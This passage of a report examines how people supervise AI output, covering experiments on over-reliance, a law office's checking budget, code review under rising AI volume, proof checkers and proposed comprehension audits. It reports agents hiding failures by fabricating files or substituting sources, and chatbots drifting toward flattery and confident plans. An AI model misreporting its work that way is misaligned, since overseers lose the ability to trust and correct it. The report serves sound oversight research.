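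An office could also look for signs of careless use. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people used a chatbot that the researchers had supplied with plausible falsehoods. Those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and start without reading the task properly. Some accepted false statements even after hesitating over them, so an office should make it easy to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

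**Workload.** The case for checking the riskiest outputs first and limiting each reviewer's caseload rests on simple arithmetic, as the example of the 200 letters showed. But arithmetic cannot show whether reviewers will use the extra time to check.

### Tested or only recommended?

| Measure | Best evidence | Wrong output accepted | Right output accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Trial with medical students | No clear change in advice-taking, though the advice was not clearly wrong | Not tested |
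| AI training | No comparison with untrained people | Unknown | Unknown |
| Step-by-step explanation | Trial with radiologists | Unclear, though overall accuracy rose | Unclear |
| Cognitive forcing | Several experiments, mixed results | Fell from 64% to 48% in the best-known one | Probably fell slightly |
| Written reasons | Trial with university students | Fell from 65% to 41% | No fall |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Trial with doctors | Probably fell, since scores rose 7.6 points | Unclear |
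| Accountability for accuracy | Flight simulator experiment | Fell | Unknown for chatbots |
| Planted errors, risk-based checks, caseload limits | Recommended, but apparently untested with chatbot users | Unknown | Unknown |

None of these trials followed people for months. Over time, people could start writing stock phrases as their reasons and stop noticing the traffic lights, so an organisation should test these measures again after the novelty has worn off.

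### Choosing measures for a law office

Suppose a small law office uses a chatbot to draft the ten briefs it files each month. A typical brief has 30 citations and 40 statements about what witnesses said at trial. A paralegal has 60 hours a month to check the briefs.

The office should first make the checks quicker by telling the chatbot to give a transcript page and an exact quotation for every statement about the trial. The paralegal can then check a statement in two minutes instead of searching the transcript for ten. Reading the relevant passage of a cited decision takes six minutes.

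| | With page references | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 30 citations | 180 minutes | 180 minutes |
| 40 statements about the trial | 80 minutes | 400 minutes |
| One brief | 4 hours 20 minutes | 9 hours 40 minutes |
| Ten briefs | 43 hours | 97 hours |

Page references let the paralegal check all the work in the time available, when the office would otherwise have to leave more than a third of it unchecked. The chatbot may invent a page reference too, but the paralegal will find that out when they open the page.

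Next, the office asks for written reasons that are hard to fake. Beside each citation, the paralegal copies the sentence from the decision that supports the point. A comment such as "worth adding" isn't enough, and nobody can copy a sentence from a case that doesn't exist. This requirement would also have helped with the lawyer in the earlier example who misdescribed real cases.

These checks cover only what is in the draft. To catch omissions, the lawyer takes 20 minutes before opening the draft to list the main arguments and the facts that most hurt the client, then looks for each one in it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, and it is worth the annoyance because a missing argument can lose an appeal.

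The office could have a second model mark suspicious passages, but the paralegal should use the marks to decide what to read first, not what to skip. A partner also tests the paralegal every few months by adding false statements to copies of old briefs. Adding them to a live brief would be reckless, because one might reach the court.

The lawyer who signs the brief is responsible for its accuracy. The office limits AI-drafted briefs to 13 a month, the most that the paralegal can check in 60 hours, and has to pay for more checking before it accepts a fourteenth.

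## Can people supervise AI that produces more than they can read?

People can supervise more AI output than they can read if they have another reliable way to tell whether it is right. Mathematics has an excellent one and software has a partial one, but most legal, medical and administrative work has nothing comparable. The law office in the last example could check everything because one paralegal can check ten briefs a month, but an AI agent could probably draft that many in an afternoon.

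### What a supervisor sees of a long task

An agent that works for hours makes hundreds of small choices. Its supervisor usually sees a plan at the start, a summary at the end and the finished product.

Suppose a hospital has an agent analyse a survey that asked 1,000 patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10. The 800 who answered gave an average of 5, and the other 200 left the question blank. If the agent records the blanks as zeros, the average drops to 4. The plan included a step to "clean the data", the summary lists that step as done, and the chart shows an average of 4. If last year's average was 5, the hospital will conclude that its patients' pain has fallen by a fifth. The supervisor could read the plan, the summary and the chart carefully and find nothing wrong.

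Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that experienced developers often treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. An agent's summary of its work can be unreliable too. Mitchell and colleagues also cite work in which agents that ran into obstacles hid their failures by substituting sources or fabricating files. Watching agents live doesn't solve the problem, because they produce reasoning, commands and intermediate files faster than anyone can read them.

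### Defects in code that passed its check

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people supervise a programming agent. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some had deliberately stopped checking work that mattered little, which can be sensible. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped. One said that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

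In the main experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it was visibly broken and failed an automatic check, and in the remaining two it passed the check but contained a defect the researchers had planted. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

They readily spotted the visible failures but handed in code with the silent defect in 43 of 71 tasks (61%). In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

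Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to separate three kinds of supervision.

| Supervision | What it means | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How well people think they checked | Their ratings of their own confidence and thoroughness |
| Behavioural | What they visibly did to check | Running the code, rereading the requirements, questioning the agent |
| Effective | Whether the checking worked | Whether they fixed the defect |

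Nearly everyone did some checking beyond the automatic check, so a manager watching them would have seen diligent supervision, but most of the failures came later.

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In two more tasks, participants fixed the defect by inspecting and editing the code.

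One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not reveal this, nor would asking the agent to "check the code". A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see at once that the balance was not zero. Participants already checked 92% of the time, so telling them to check more would have achieved little. They needed to work out what could go wrong and test for it.

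The 61% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, because participants fixed one defect 75% of the time and another only 8%. Participants also had little at stake, but two thirds of their tasks contained faulty code, which gave them far more reason to be suspicious than most users have.

Seeing the agent fail may have briefly made people more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is only weak evidence.

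### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents, as companies now build them, weaken the abilities that supervisors need.

They argue first that people using an agent have to divide their attention between pursuing their own goal and approving actions, judging results and anticipating harm. After approving many requests in a row, people stop reading them. The older research on complacency and the code review records described below both support this part of the argument well.

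The evidence is mixed on whether people who delegate work lose the skill to judge it, as the section on learning showed. Dissanayake and colleagues found that better programmers caught more silent defects, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, so a loss of skill would matter. But participants who often used agents did no worse than those who seldom did. Participants also improved during the study, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three.

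That improvement is a problem for the slogan, though perhaps not for the argument. Between the two rounds, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed. At work, people seldom learn which errors they let through, so they have less chance to improve. Practice may make supervisors better when they get feedback and worse when they do not, and a one-session experiment cannot show what happens over years.

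The most speculative part of the argument concerns training. Developers often train agents to do more of what people approve. Suppose tired users approve 80% of plans that describe their own uncertainties and 95% of plans that are short and confident. Training on those approvals will favour short, confident plans, which are harder to question, even if they contain just as many errors. This can happen without any developer intending it. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop and offer no measurements of it in a working product, but chatbots have already learned to flatter users in a similar way.

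They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that authorising an agent's actions in the middle of a long plan is harder than judging a document returned by a search engine. The distinction is fair, but the gains in the programming experiment suggest that people can adapt to some extent if somebody tells them what they missed.

Others reply that better-trained agents will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated this, and that approvals from inattentive people are a poor basis for training such agents. However, a large enough fall in errors can make up for weaker checks, as the insurance clerk example showed.

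Several of their remedies reduce how much a person has to supervise at once. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the supervisor can see how they fit. Supervisors could work in shifts on long tasks. An organisation could also watch for reviews that take no longer as the work gets more complex. This monitoring is workplace surveillance, as they acknowledge, and managers might use it to judge employees' performance instead.

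### Three times as many code changes

Software companies are the best place to study how the volume of work affects supervision, because they keep detailed records of who reviews what. Programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technical chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The company's total number of changes had grown 3.1 times but its pool of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

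The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened to every 100 changes.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
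| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The share of changes reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84% by the end, so these tools probably reviewed most of the changes that people skipped. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment doubled. Such approvals don't prove carelessness, but reviewers seem to have had time to read only a limited number of changes carefully and to have approved the rest with less care.

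Public projects show a similar decline in the depth of code review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined reviews in more than 2,000 AI-related open-source repositories. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, before agents were common. For changes with no detected AI use, the figure was 46%. Reviewers' attention may have fallen less than the comment rate did, because AI may have already fixed some of the small problems that people used to comment on.

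AI reviewers don't necessarily help developers keep up with code review. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't, though the most overloaded developers may have been the most likely to adopt it. One company, StrongDM, has stopped trying to keep up and instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

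Google says AI generates 75% of its new code and developers then review it, as The Decoder reported in *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that people remain involved in AI research even as parts of it become automated. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure measures involvement, but someone can steer an agent through a whole project by describing what they want, without reading any of the code.

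### What a stable revert rate shows

Programmers can revert, or undo, a change that causes trouble. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that were reverts did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers would have had to revert more changes if AI had added a lot of obviously broken code to the product.

It is much weaker evidence about errors that nobody has noticed. The revert rate is roughly

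$$r = d \times n$$

where $d$ is the share of changes that are defective and $n$ is the share of defects that somebody notices and undoes. Suppose that 5% of changes are defective and people undo 40% of those, which gives a revert rate of 2%. If the defect rate doubles to 10% and people undo only 20% of the defects because they read less, the rate is still 2%. But among 310 changes there are now about 25 defects left in the product, where there used to be 3 among 100.

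Nobody knows whether this happened at the company. Engineers can also repair a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all changes grew 1.8 times. He and his colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. But some security flaws do no visible harm until an attacker finds them, possibly years later.

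### Tests and proof checkers

People can sometimes check whether something works without reading it. Programmers, for example, run tests that feed a program chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A test can run thousands of times in the time it takes to read a page of code.

The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed a test, however, because a test covers only what its writer thought of. Asking the same agent to write both the program and the tests is risky, since a case missing from the program, such as refunds, may also be missing from the tests. A second AI might help, but the study of 416 raters found that AI models tend to fail on the same questions. It is safer for a person to write down, before seeing the code, some rules that the program's results must satisfy. "A charge followed by an equal refund leaves the balance unchanged" takes a minute to write,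 and a computer can then test it with thousands of amounts.

Proof checkers are more powerful. An author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, people can know that the theorem is true as written without reading the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). If each of the roughly 400 others took a week to check, one specialist would need nearly eight years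 to check them all.

A proof checker would reject a step that depends on a wrong sign. It can't check whether the theorem is the one the author meant to prove, so a person still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. In Lean's counting numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. A mathematician who overlooked this could approve a formal statement that means something different from the sentence in the paper. But a ten-line statement may have a ten-thousand-line proof, so the checker leaves people with much less to read, and what remains is the part that needs human judgement.

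### Tasks without a checker

Most consequential work has only partial checks of this kind.

| Task | A check that avoids reading everything | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Compare the totals with the bank statement | A payment in the wrong category |
| Legal brief | Look up whether each case exists | A case that doesn't support the point, or a missing argument |
| Benefits decision | Compare income with the legal limit | Whether someone had a good reason to quit a job |
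| Diagnosis | See whether the patient recovers | Errors that need correcting before then |
| Summary of a long record | Confirm that each quotation appears in the record | An important fact that the summary leaves out |

These tasks lack a complete and precise statement of what a right answer would be. Nobody can fully specify "a fair summary of this trial", so no program can confirm that a summary is fair. Scientific ideas are also hard to check, because even a precisely stated hypothesis can take months of laboratory work to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

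### Comprehension audits

Another approach is to test whether the people responsible for AI's work understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose this for companies that build the most advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the code, including code for training its successors. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

In a comprehension audit, an independent expert picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, studies it, and then questions the people responsible at short notice. The questioning lasts perhaps 90 minutes and resembles a doctoral thesis defense. The people being questioned may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain what the team built, why, and how it can fail. They don't have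 to explain a model's internal workings, since nobody in the field fully can.

If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything. Individuals would face no punishment, partly so that they don't become the kind of scapegoats Elish described.

The auditors would examine only a sample. If a share $f$ of all projects would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

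$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a quarter of projects are failing, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If 5% are failing, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. A modest programme could therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but would often miss an isolated one. It would also give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, since one failure in 17 audits is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 29%.

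No company has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that their grading rules are immature. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it, and a company racing its competitors may weaken the rules. A team could also cram for an audit, although short notice and unexpected questions make that harder. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would make a trial practical, but neither has agreed to have its staff's understanding tested.

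A bigger limitation is that people can understand a system and still miss its defects. The seven advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to fix 43% of the silent defects. An audit could show that a team is able to supervise its agents, but measuring how many errors the team catches would take a separate test.

Outside AI companies, a much shorter version could be useful wherever someone signs AI-produced work. A judge could ask a lawyer to explain, without AI, what the main witnesses said at trial and where that testimony appears in the transcript. Stephen Aarons, who filed the brief with invented testimony in New Mexico, would have had trouble doing this.
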